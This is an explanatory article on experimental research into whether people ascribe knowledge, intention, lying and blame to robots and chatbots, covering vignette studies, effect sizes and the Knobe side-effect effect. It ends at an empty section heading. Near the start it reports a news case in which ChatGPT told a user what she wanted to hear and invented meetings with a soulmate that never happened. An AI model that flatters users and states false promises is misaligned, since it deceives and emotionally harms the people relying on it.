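# How people attribute intention, blame and betrayal to robots and chatbots

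## How experiments test ordinary judgements about machines

People often describe robots and chatbots in words they otherwise use only for each other. They say that a robot knew what it was doing, that a chatbot lied, or that a companion app betrayed its user. Psychologists and experimental philosophers run studies to find out when people say such things about a machine, whether they apply the words by the same rules as for humans, and whether they mean them literally. These researchers study folk usage, which is how people without special training apply a word such as "intentionally" or "blame". Much of their work concerns mental-state ascription, which means saying that something knows, believes, wants or intends.

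A February 2026 news story, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026), reported on Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who used ChatGPT to work on her scripts. In the spring of 2025 the chatbot began to produce messages about her past lives, and then gave a date and a beach where she would meet her soulmate. Small went and nobody came. The chatbot named a bookstore and a new date, and again nobody came. When she confronted it, the reply included the words "maybe I'm just the voice that betrayed you". Small later said the chatbot had reflected and expanded on what she wanted to hear, "so I was engaging with myself".

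A user who says "my chatbot betrayed me" may mean that a party she trusted wronged her, or only that it hurts as much as if a friend had done it. We can't tell which from the sentence alone. Researchers can offer her a weaker wording, such as "it gave me false information", and see whether she prefers it. They can also tell the same story to many people, replacing the chatbot with a human friend for half of them. If the same facts, such as whether the friend or chatbot knew that nobody was coming, make "betrayed" seem more or less apt in both versions, people are using the word for the machine much as they use it for a person. Both tests provide some evidence, but neither is conclusive, since an angry person may insist on the stronger word.

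### What experimental philosophy is

*Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) defines experimental philosophy as the use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. The field took shape in the early 2000s, partly in reaction to an older practice, the method of cases. A philosopher using this method to define "intentional" imagines various situations, judges whether the word applies in each, and adjusts the definition to fit her judgements. Experimental philosophers study such intuitions with experiments instead of consulting their own (Mallon et al., 2017, *Experimental philosophy*).

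The philosopher Frank Jackson, who defended the older method, agreed that it is an empirical question what intuitions people have. But he thought philosophers could usually answer it informally, by consulting their own intuitions or putting a case to their students. Experimental philosophers reply that a class is a small sample, that students copy each other and defer to the teacher, and that the teacher hears what she expects to hear. So they use individual questionnaires, larger samples and statistics.

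A formal survey can give a different result from informal questioning, as an example about pain shows. The philosopher Christopher Hill reported that everyone he had asked dismissed as absurd the idea that an injured soldier might have a severe pain without feeling it. Reuter and Sytsma then gave 57 people a short story about soldiers who neither show nor report pain until the battle is over, and 70.2% chose the description in which the soldier has a pain but does not feel it. Other researchers have criticised this work, but they have figures to argue over. Philosophers' intuitions about machines call for extra caution, because a philosopher with a settled theory of whether computers can have beliefs is a poor guide to how everyone else talks.

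Some critics have dismissed the field as amateur psychology. Sytsma and colleagues concede that some early studies did not meet current standards, but point out that sample sizes have since grown and that researchers increasingly register their predictions before collecting data.

### A vignette study step by step

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written stories that participants read before answering questions. The best-known is about a company chairman whose plan has a side effect on the environment. Studies of machines usually use an agent-swap design, in which researchers keep the story fixed and change only who acts. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) is a good example.

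In their story, Jarvis looks after the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield. The fertilizer pollutes the local groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the season was dry, so that many people fell ill, or so rainy that nobody did. This gave them twelve versions.

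The researchers randomly assigned each participant one version to read. Random assignment makes this an experiment rather than an opinion poll, because it spreads harsh judges, lenient judges and people who love robots roughly evenly across the twelve groups. If the groups then answer differently, the likely cause is the difference in the text.

After reading the story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, wanted to, and did so intentionally. A second screen offered four ways of describing Jarvis's state of mind, from "knew" to the more guarded "had information", so that anyone who had meant "knew" figuratively could say so. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people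 do small tasks for pay. They dropped those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds, which left 513, or about 43 per version. They then compared the groups' mean ratings.

### Main effects, interactions and effect sizes

An invented example makes the statistics easier to follow. Imagine that 100 people read about a careless delivery, 25 in each of four versions. The agent is a human or a robot, and somebody either gets hurt or does not. These are the made-up mean ratings of blame on a scale from 1 to 7:

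| Invented mean blame | Somebody gets hurt | Nobody gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 4 |
| Robot | 4 | 4 |

A main effect is the difference that one factor makes, averaged over the others. The human's average blame is 5 and the robot's is 4, so the main effect of agent is one point. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here an injury adds two points to the human's blame and nothing to the robot's. The main effect alone would mislead in this example, because people blame the robot less only when someone gets hurt.

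Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large. In a big enough sample even a trivial difference passes this test, so they also report how large the effect is. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. In the invented example, the mean blame ratings for the human and the robot differ by two points when somebody gets hurt. If the standard deviation in each group is 2, d is 2 divided by 2, or 1.0. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the human version gives more blame than a randomly chosen reader of the robot version about 76% of the time.

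Partial eta squared suits designs with several factors. It is a proportion: the variation in the answers that an effect accounts for, divided by that same variation plus the variation that remains unexplained. Written out,

partial eta squared = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error)),

where SS stands for a sum of squared differences. In the invented study each of the 100 people belongs to an agent group whose mean lies half a point from the overall mean of 4.5, so SS for agent is 100 × 0.5², or 25. The spread of individuals around the mean of their own version gives an SS for error of 384. The result is 25 / 409, or about 0.06. The interaction also happens to come out at 0.06.

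Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the matching values for partial eta squared are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these thresholds are arbitrary. An intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would be valuable even with a d of only 0.1. He advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature, and comparing partial eta squared values only between studies of similar design.

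The effects in the fertilizer study are easy to compare because they all come from one experiment. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected these readers' judgements far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Partial eta squared for knowledge was 0.219 for blame and 0.189 for wrongness, compared with 0.038 and a negligible 0.001 for type of agent. Agent type and outcome also interacted for blame (0.040), so harm did not change blame for the robot in the same way as for the human and the company.

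### Judgements that are easy to confuse

The fertilizer study used separate questions about wrongness, blame and intention because people answer them differently, so a result for one cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

People may agree that an agent caused a harm but deny that it acted intentionally, because causing something only requires bringing it about, as a thunderstorm can. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a 2014 study of trolley dilemmas (stories in which somebody can save several people by sacrificing one), participants rated the same agents on several such words. In the version with a train, the mean ratings were 4.31 for "caused", 3.25 for "blame" and 2.69 for "intentionally".

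Wrongness is a judgement about an act, while blame is a judgement that someone or something deserves moral criticism for what happened. The psychologist Fiery Cushman separated the two with a story about Jenny, who welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. He varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether the partner got burnt. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) summarises the results: Jenny's beliefs and desires affected both judgements, but the burn affected blame and made almost no difference to wrongness. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, a 2024 study, found that whether the agent had caused the harm also mattered more for blame than for wrongness.

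*Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* uses "wrong" more strictly than Cushman does, calling an act wrong simply because it breaks a norm, often whatever the agent had in mind. In this sense, a robot could do wrong without having a mind. Asking in advance what a robot should do raises a separate question, about which norms apply to the robot rather than whether it has broken one.

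"Responsible" is the least useful of these words. Guglielmo found that researchers use it to mean causing something, having a duty ("who is responsible for cleaning up?") or deserving blame. Participants who call a robot responsible for an accident may mean only that the robot caused it.

Unlike the other notions, betrayal requires a relationship of trust. A trusted party betrays someone by voluntarily violating expectations central to their relationship. Jarvis may deserve blame for poisoning strangers, but he cannot betray them, because they never relied on him.

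### Two ways to define alignment

In AI research, alignment means that an AI system agrees with the goals or values it should serve. Some definitions are based on behaviour, so a system is aligned if it does what people intend. Others are based on motive, so a system is aligned if it has the right goals or is trying to do the right thing.

Definitions of alignment by behaviour and by motive are both in current use. Researchers mostly work with "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), because they still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a model as misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In an influential definition by motive, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a system A aligned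 with a human H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" (quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2022). Carlsmith himself combines behaviour and motive, defining misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives (quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026).

Judging a system by its motives can give a different verdict from judging it by its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues note in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that a system with the right intentions can still make mistakes. Such a system is aligned if we judge its motives, even though its behaviour has failed. A bad outcome is even weaker evidence of misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. The distinction between outcomes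 and motives is close to the one between asking what Jarvis caused and asking what Jarvis wanted.

### Limits of the method

Participants in the fertilizer study read a few sentences about a fictional robot, while Small was spending ten or more hours a day talking to ChatGPT, which called itself Solara and made promises to her. Someone who gives a fictional robot a 3 for blame may react quite differently to a chatbot that has hurt her, and vignette studies cannot measure that difference.

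Researchers also tend to write the disputed point into their stories as fact. Half of Stuart and Kneer's participants read the sentence "Jarvis knows this" before they rated whether Jarvis knew. Without that sentence, people might blame the robot less simply because they assumed it knew less. But a participant who then agrees that the robot knew may only be showing that she has read the text. In the same story, the robot can make its own decisions. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that their participants may have pictured a humanlike machine from the distant future, and they suggest repeating the study with a plain "AI-in-a-box". They also say that people who blame a machine may be mistaken, so a high rating does not make the machine a proper target of blame.

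ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most people who took part in studies before 2023 had little experience of talking with a machine. By January 2026, OpenAI put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 800 million (NPR, 2026). Experience might make people more willing to say that a chatbot knows or lies, because it talks as if it does, or less willing, because they have seen it fail in ways no person would. Researchers therefore need to repeat older studies with people who use chatbots before applying the results to them.

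## Whether people mean it when they say a machine knows, wants or lies

Suppose a care robot gives a patient a drug she is allergic to, and her daughter says "the robot knew". The daughter may mean that it literally knew, as a nurse would have. She may be speaking metaphorically, as people do when they say the printer hates them. Or she may be using "knew" as shorthand for "had the information", because the robot had the patient's file and the allergy was in it. In that last sense, her statement is true even if the robot has no mind.

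People also use mental words for machines because the words help them predict what a machine will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the circuits or the program, so she predicts its moves by asking what would be rational, given the rules and the aim of the game. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to predict its behavior. She can do this without believing that the computer really wants to win. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compare taking this stance to watching a cartoon. Viewers understand that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks who are stealing his pancakes, without thinking that he exists.

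### Four wordings on one screen

Stuart and Kneer used the second screen of the fertilizer study to test whether participants meant "knew" literally. Participants rated their agreement with four sentences from 1 to 7: Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks) that it would be, Jarvis had information that it would be, and Jarvis was aware that it would be. People who had used "knew" figuratively for the robot could rate the plain "knew" lower than the version in quotation marks or "had information", which readers of the human version had no reason to do.

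The choice of words made a small difference overall (partial eta squared 0.015), but that difference was much the same whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. The interaction between wording and agent had a partial eta squared of 0.004 and a p-value of 0.39, which means that if people had the same preferences for all three agents, chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large in about 39% of such studies. Stuart and Kneer concluded that they could take the ascriptions of knowledge literally.

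A null result is weak support for that. To show that two groups are alike, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out one that large. Stuart and Kneer did not run one. Their figures do make a big difference between robot and human unlikely, but half of the participants had read that Jarvis did not know about the pollution, and so had reason to reject all four sentences. That leaves about 85 people per type of agent whose answers could reveal a preference.

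The design also made it easy to agree with every sentence, because participants rated each one separately and never had to choose between them. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so agreeing with "had information" doesn't show that participants had changed their minds about "knew". They had already rated "Jarvis knew" on the previous screen, which may have made them want to be consistent.

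Participants treated "knew" in quotation marks the same way whether it described a robot or a human employee. The marks suggest that the subject didn't really know, so a careful reader who thinks robots know things only figuratively should find them right for the robot and odd for the employee. Participants may think that a robot can literally know something, or they may have ignored the punctuation. A forced choice between "really knew" and "only had the information" would separate these possibilities better.

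The experiment is less informative about wanting, because participants on average disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was and whether or not he knew about the pollution. They treated the robot like the human only in that they attributed the desire to neither.

### A robot in the kitchen

To study how people explain behaviour, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 university students eight captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman in the pictures shown to 47 of the students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. The pictures showed behaviours such as mopping the floor, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was. They also rated how plausibly each of seven kinds of cause explained it: a conscious goal, an action,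 an outcome, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, or some feature of the surroundings.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for intention was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. Thellman and colleagues also report that the students found the explanations equally plausible for both in 46 of 58 comparisons. (Seven explanations of eight behaviours would make 56, so 58 seems to be a mistake.) "Equally plausible" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, a difference had to exceed about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones.

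Nine of the twelve exceptions concerned dispositions and goals. For five of the eight behaviours, the students thought a disposition was a better explanation of the woman's behaviour than of the robot's (3.6 against 2.6 for breaking the glass, for example). The Swedish word on the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", so they may just have been reluctant to give a robot a personality. For goals, which Ellis scored higher depended on the behaviour. The students thought it unlikely that either Ellis had burnt the cake in pursuit of a conscious goal, but they gave the robot a higher score than the woman (2.3 against 1.4). The woman scored higher for making a fantastic cake (6.4 against 5.8).

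One possible reason is that people expect a machine to do only what somebody programmed it to do, mishaps included, and call that its "goal", which would be a different sense of the word. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that students may have understood terms such as "intention" differently when the picture showed a robot. This is possible even when the average ratings match.

The students also thought the robot had much less control than the woman over lying about the dinner (d = 0.84), although they rated the two lies as about equally intentional.

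### Whether a robot can lie

Philosophers often define a lie as a statement that is false, that the speaker believes is false, and that the speaker intends to deceive with. Studies of English-speaking adults suggest that actual falsity matters least of these three conditions, since most people say that someone can lie with a true statement if she believes it is false and wants to deceive. Lying is therefore a useful test for machines, because a person who says that a robot lied seems to credit it with a belief and an intention.

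Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, analysed answers from 333 people in the United States about a story set in a London hotel. Ken, the receptionist, is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks for Mary, the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. In half of the versions Mary is in her office. In the others she has gone out without Ken noticing, so his statement happens to be true. Each participant read one version and answered several yes-or-no questions.

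| Percentage answering yes | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, statement true by accident | Robot, statement true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92 | 92 | 75 | 64 |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83 | 85 | 97 | 78 |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98 | 97 | 16 | 18 |

Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the others are calculated from his regression coefficients. When the statement was true, fewer people said that the robot had lied than that the human had, but the difference was not significant. The difference in intention to deceive, 97% against 78%, was significant. Kneer's conclusion that people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans is right for the false statement but a little too strong for the true one.

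A user who complains that a chatbot lied to her may mean only that it told her something false. Most of Kneer's participants can't have meant that, since 64% said that the robot had lied when what it said was true. They must have been judging by what the robot thought or was trying to do. But the story had told them what the robot thought, and they could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't say whether they meant "lied" figuratively. A reader can apply the ordinary rules for "lie" within a story about a robot, as she would in a story about Donald Duck, without believing that any real machine has beliefs.

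People don't use such words for everything a machine does, though. In a study Kneer ran with Mikalonytė, participants accepted that a painting by an AI system could be art, but were unwilling to say that the system wanted to make a painting, believed it was making one, or made one intentionally. If "intentionally" were just a loose way of talking about machines, people should apply it to painting as readily as to lying. Kneer suggests that people ascribe intentions to machines more readily when the question is a moral one.

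### Saying outright that a robot has a mind

Someone may agree that a robot remembers and plans but still deny that it has a mind. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) distinguish mind perception, which is rating particular mental capacities, from mind ascription, which is stating explicitly that something has a mind. They reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. Participants rated Ray on 20 mental capacities from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind.

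About half said yes. In every study, people on average rated Ray's basic abilities, such as moving independently, above the midpoint of the scale and its capacity to feel below it. Yet the rating for feeling was the best predictor of a yes. Each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, enough to raise a 50% chance to 64%. An extra point for basic abilities multiplied the odds by 1.40, and ratings of social and moral reasoning made no reliable difference. Koban and Banks point out that people may decide Ray has a mind because it seems to feel, or may decide first and then rate its feelings to match.

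The scale groups knowledge with perception and memory, among the abilities that people attribute to robots fairly easily. So a person might sincerely say that a robot knew something without believing that it has a mind, let alone that it can feel sorry.

### When the robot does harm

Psychologists have made opposite predictions about how attacking someone affects the mind people see in a robot. According to moral typecasting theory, people see anyone who helps or harms another as a capable agent, so the robot should seem to have more of a mind. Research on dehumanisation suggests it should seem to have less, because people tend to see wrongdoers as less than fully human.

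In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) found support for dehumanisation in three experiments. In the first, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacked an old man who had tripped or failed to support him. They credited the attacker with less agency (abilities such as planning and self-control) and less consciousness than the other robot. In the second, 112 people rated a pictured robot with a club as less able to feel than one reaching out to help. In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an old man in the back or ran to him as he fell. The attacker got lower ratings for agency, consciousness and feeling, and this held for the human as much as for the robot. Some items, such as "understanding right from wrong", may have prompted people to condemn the kick as well as judge what the attacker could do.

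Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, 30 people saw photographs of real robots and learned a story about each. For example, one robot reported children to the secret police, another assembled orders in a warehouse, and a third taught social skills to people with autism. Participants then rated each robot's behaviour from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional). Robots with negative stories scored about 10 points higher than those with neutral stories, while positive stories made no significant difference. The average across all robots was −7, so participants leaned slightly towards mechanistic explanations overall.

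The two studies are compatible because their main ratings measured different things. Swiderska and Küster mainly asked what the robot could do and feel, while Maier and colleagues asked whether it acted on purpose. When Swiderska and Küster also asked about purpose, their results were similar to those of the later study. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the attack as more intentional than the help in both the pictures (5.89 against 4.71) and the animation (6.30 against 4.52). In the written version, however, they hesitated to call either behaviour intentional. People can think that a robot meant to hurt someone while also thinking that it understands and feels very little. Harm may not fully explain the difference in ratings, since a kick in the back looks planned, while running to a falling man could be a reflex.

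Maier and colleagues also recorded brain activity. A negative story changed the response to a robot's face within 130 to 180 milliseconds, and participants rated the same neutral faces as looking more hostile. The brain response came too quickly for participants to be choosing a metaphor, but a quick impression is not a belief, and people see anger in drawn faces too. The recordings did not show a fast emotional response that similar stories produce when the face is human.

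### Chatbots, cars and a robot puppy

Most of these experiments used an imaginary robot or a humanoid one, and people judge other kinds of systems differently. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant rated half of them on scales from 0 to 100, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

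Participants gave the systems low to moderate scores for agency, here meaning the ability to plan and to control oneself. Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest at 39, about the same as a chicken. Chatbots such as ChatGPT scored in the middle, and Jennie, a robot puppy, scored lowest at 22. Jennie had the highest score of the 14 systems for experience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, but that score was only 17. ChatGPT's experience score did not differ significantly from a rock's.

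The systems ranked differently again on moral agency, which Ladak and colleagues measured by asking how wrong it would be for the system to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla self-driving car scored highest of the systems, at 55, similar to a chimpanzee. Cicero, despite its planning, scored higher than only two of the others. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of how much damage each system could do. If so, when people say the car would be responsible, we can infer little about how much of a mind they think it has.

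People's answers about chatbots seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a majority of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. In another American survey from 2024, which Ladak and colleagues cite, only 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient, defined as able to have positive and negative experiences. These figures can both be right, because rating a chatbot slightly above the minimum on a scale is a much weaker claim than saying it can have good and bad experiences.

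A short video can also change how much of a mind people attribute to chatbots. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video of under five minutes or no video. The videos presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how far such models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, while those who had watched the machine or tool video gave about the same ratings as those who had watched none. Chen and colleagues found the same nine months later with 604 people.

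The companion video described the models as having agency and intentions, so some viewers may have repeated what they had just heard. Even so, if five minutes of video can shift the answers, many people probably don't have a settled view of what a chatbot is. There may then be no clear answer to whether they "really" meant that it intends things.

### Belief, pretence and points in between

Besides speaking literally, metaphorically or in shorthand, someone who says that a chatbot is conscious might be doing several other things. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that the statement might express. Strategic pretence is at one end of the list. For example, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika advertises it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, while a help page on its site says that Replika is not sentient.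 Other speakers give the answer they think a survey expects, or show loyalty to an online community of fans. Some make believe because it makes the conversation more enjoyable. Some treat the chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without believing that it is. The rest of the list runs from half-belief through ordinary belief to delusion.

All ten speakers might give the same answer on a questionnaire. Peters notes that studies of whether people think AI is conscious have relied entirely on self-report. Self-report can also mislead in the other direction. A user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

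Peters suggests that someone who believes the idea will use it in reasoning and decisions, and may hold on to it when she meets evidence against it. Researchers could test beliefs about lying in the same way. After participants read about Ken the robot, researchers could ask them to predict whether it would mislead the next guest, or to say what it was trying to achieve. They could also give participants a plain description of how Ken's software picks a reply, then ask again whether it lied. A person who had only been speaking loosely should give up the word easily, while someone who meant it should either defend it or explain what changed her mind. The experiments with Jarvis, Ellis and Ken included no such follow-up.

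## Whether machines are said to cause side effects intentionally

In the fertilizer story, Jarvis is trying to increase a potato harvest, and the polluted groundwater is a side effect. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe calls an outcome a side effect when someone chooses an action knowing it will cause that outcome, but doesn't act for that purpose. For example, a woman who drives to work knows she is wearing down her tyres, but that isn't why she drives.

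Philosophers have disagreed about whether a side effect can be intentional. Michael Bratman thought that some are. Alfred Mele argued in 2001 that none are, though he later retracted this. Knobe tested what people without a theory would say, and his experiment has since become the standard way to study the question, including for robots.

### The chairman experiment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, questioned 78 people in a public park in Manhattan, each about one of two randomly assigned stories. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment. The help version is the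 same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

Of those who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he had intentionally helped it. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that recreates well-known experiments with simulated participants, 39 people read each story, so these percentages represent 32 and 9 people. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

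This is the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, in which people call a foreseen bad side effect intentional more often than a matching good one. It is puzzling because the chairman seems to be in the same state of mind in both stories. He knows what will happen to the environment, doesn't care, and wants the money. Most moral and legal theories assume that we first work out what someone intended and then use the answer to judge him. Here people seem to judge him first and then use that judgment to decide what he intended.

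Knobe also tested whether the result depended on companies and pollution by giving 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. The lieutenant wants to take the hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order sent them into enemy fire, 77% said he had intentionally put them there, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally taken them out of enemy fire when the order did that instead.

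Participants in both experiments rated how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to say the side effect was brought about intentionally (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain the difference in how often people called the side effect intentional. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since people could equally have given more blame because they thought the harm was intentional.

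### Replications in Germany and Iran

Researchers have repeated the chairman experiment many times. FORRT's record *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two replications from large projects that retested published findings, and both succeeded. In one, Many Labs 2, the effect was larger than in the original (d = 1.75 compared with 1.45).

Most of these studies questioned people who were easy to reach, but Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of the German population. They analysed answers from 1,152 people who had read the harm version and 1,143 who had read the help version, 2,295 in total. In the harm version, 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. This gap of 83 percentage points is larger than the 59 points Knobe found.

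On a scale from 1 to 6, the Germans gave the chairman 5.18 for blame and 2.44 for praise. The 110 people who denied that he harmed the environment intentionally still gave him 3.70 for blame. So people can blame someone quite a lot for a side effect they don't consider intentional.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also examined how the effect varied between groups of people. The gap was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people with no migration background, and about 11 points larger among managers than among others. Personality made no reliable difference. Their model predicts the weakest effect for men who are first-generation immigrants, belong to a religious community and have young children, at 71% for harm and 43% for help. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to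 chance. They still think it almost certain that no single explanation fits everyone.

By contrast, a study from Iran, *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the asymmetry in any of its stories. Rasouli Manesh wrote 16 new stories, eight about harm and eight about help, and gave each to 26 university students, 416 in all.

With 26 readers per story, the gap between a harm story and a help story has to reach about 27 percentage points to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, though probably not one as large as Knobe's. Rasouli Manesh reports one chi-square test for the harm stories (106.87) and another for the help stories (39.45), both significant. But the side-effect effect is a difference between harm and help, so separate tests of each can't show whether it exists.

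The new stories may also have mattered. Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska (2021) found that the asymmetry depends partly on the unusual story Knobe told, and on how good or bad the main effect is compared with the side effect. But other stories can also produce the asymmetry. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015) used 15 new stories, each with a good and a bad version, and participants on average rated the bad side effects as clearly more intentional than the good ones. Translation is another possible cause. Japanese, for example, has at least two words for "intentionally", and a researcher in Japan tested the chairman story with both.

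The Iranian result is a reason for studies of robots to include a human version of every new story. If people don't show the asymmetry when the story is about a robot, they might not show it when the same story is about a person either.

### Why people treat harm and help differently

The main dispute is whether the asymmetry in participants' judgments is a mistake. Standard theories of intentional action leave morality out. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017) points out that these theories need revision if the asymmetry is legitimate, but not if it is an error.

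Knobe thinks that considering whether an effect is good or bad is part of knowing how to use the word "intentionally". He therefore doesn't think that a person who says the chairman harmed the environment intentionally is distorting the facts to suit her feelings.

He and the philosopher Dean Pettit later developed a version of this idea based on defaults. We call coffee at room temperature cold and beer at the same temperature warm, because we expect coffee to be hot and beer to be cold. Similarly, we expect a decent person to be against harming the environment and at least mildly in favour of helping it. The chairman is indifferent in both stories. His attitude is more favourable to the harm than we expect and less favourable to the help, so only the harm seems intentional.

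The psychologists Uttich and Lombrozo proposed another explanation, which is that we learn more about people when they break a norm than when they follow it. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) stresses that, on their account, the norm need not be a moral one. Almost any chairman would go ahead with a profitable program that also helped the environment, so we learn little about this one when he does. But if he goes ahead after being warned that the program will harm the environment, we learn that he is willing to cause that harm for money. Participants who reason like this are drawing a sensible conclusion about his attitudes from the different evidence in each case.

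Those who think the asymmetry is an error often attribute it to a desire to blame the chairman. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke argue that people dislike him, quickly decide that he is at fault, and then interpret the facts to fit that judgment. Emotion could strengthen the desire to blame, but the evidence is mixed.

Díaz and colleagues tested whether anger causes the effect. In one experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about how easily they got angry and then read one of the chairman stories. If anger caused the effect, people who angered easily should have been more likely to call the harm intentional, but they were slightly less likely to (a correlation of −0.27). In another experiment, 238 people wrote about either something that had made them extremely angry or their last trip to the grocery store. The researchers concluded that anger plays no part in the effect, though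 an unemotional wish to blame might.

Ngo and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who reacted more negatively to a harmful side effect also rated it as more intentional. Emotion didn't predict the ratings for helpful side effects, which were lower when people thought that few others would behave in the same way. The researchers therefore proposed that emotion raises the ratings for harm and that beliefs about what is common lower the ratings for help. Participants also rated a neutral side effect as more intentional than the helpful one, even though they found it much less striking, so the strength of people's emotions can't be the whole explanation.

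These results conflict less than they seem to, because Díaz and colleagues made people angry about something unrelated to the chairman, while Ngo and colleagues asked how people felt about the stories themselves. A strong negative reaction to a story may be largely disapproval, which would make it hard to separate from the unemotional wish to blame.

The asymmetry may also result from the way researchers ask the question. A participant may worry that answering "no" when asked whether the chairman intentionally harmed the environment would seem to excuse him, so she may say "yes" to condemn him, whatever she thinks about his intentions. In the help version there is nobody to condemn, so she can answer literally. McGuire (2014) goes further and argues that the effect is an experimental artefact that shows how people use words like "intentionally" in hypothetical thought experiments, not how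 they ordinarily use them.

Several of these explanations could be partly right. Knobe himself has acknowledged that there is probably no single one.

### Putting a machine in the chairman's place

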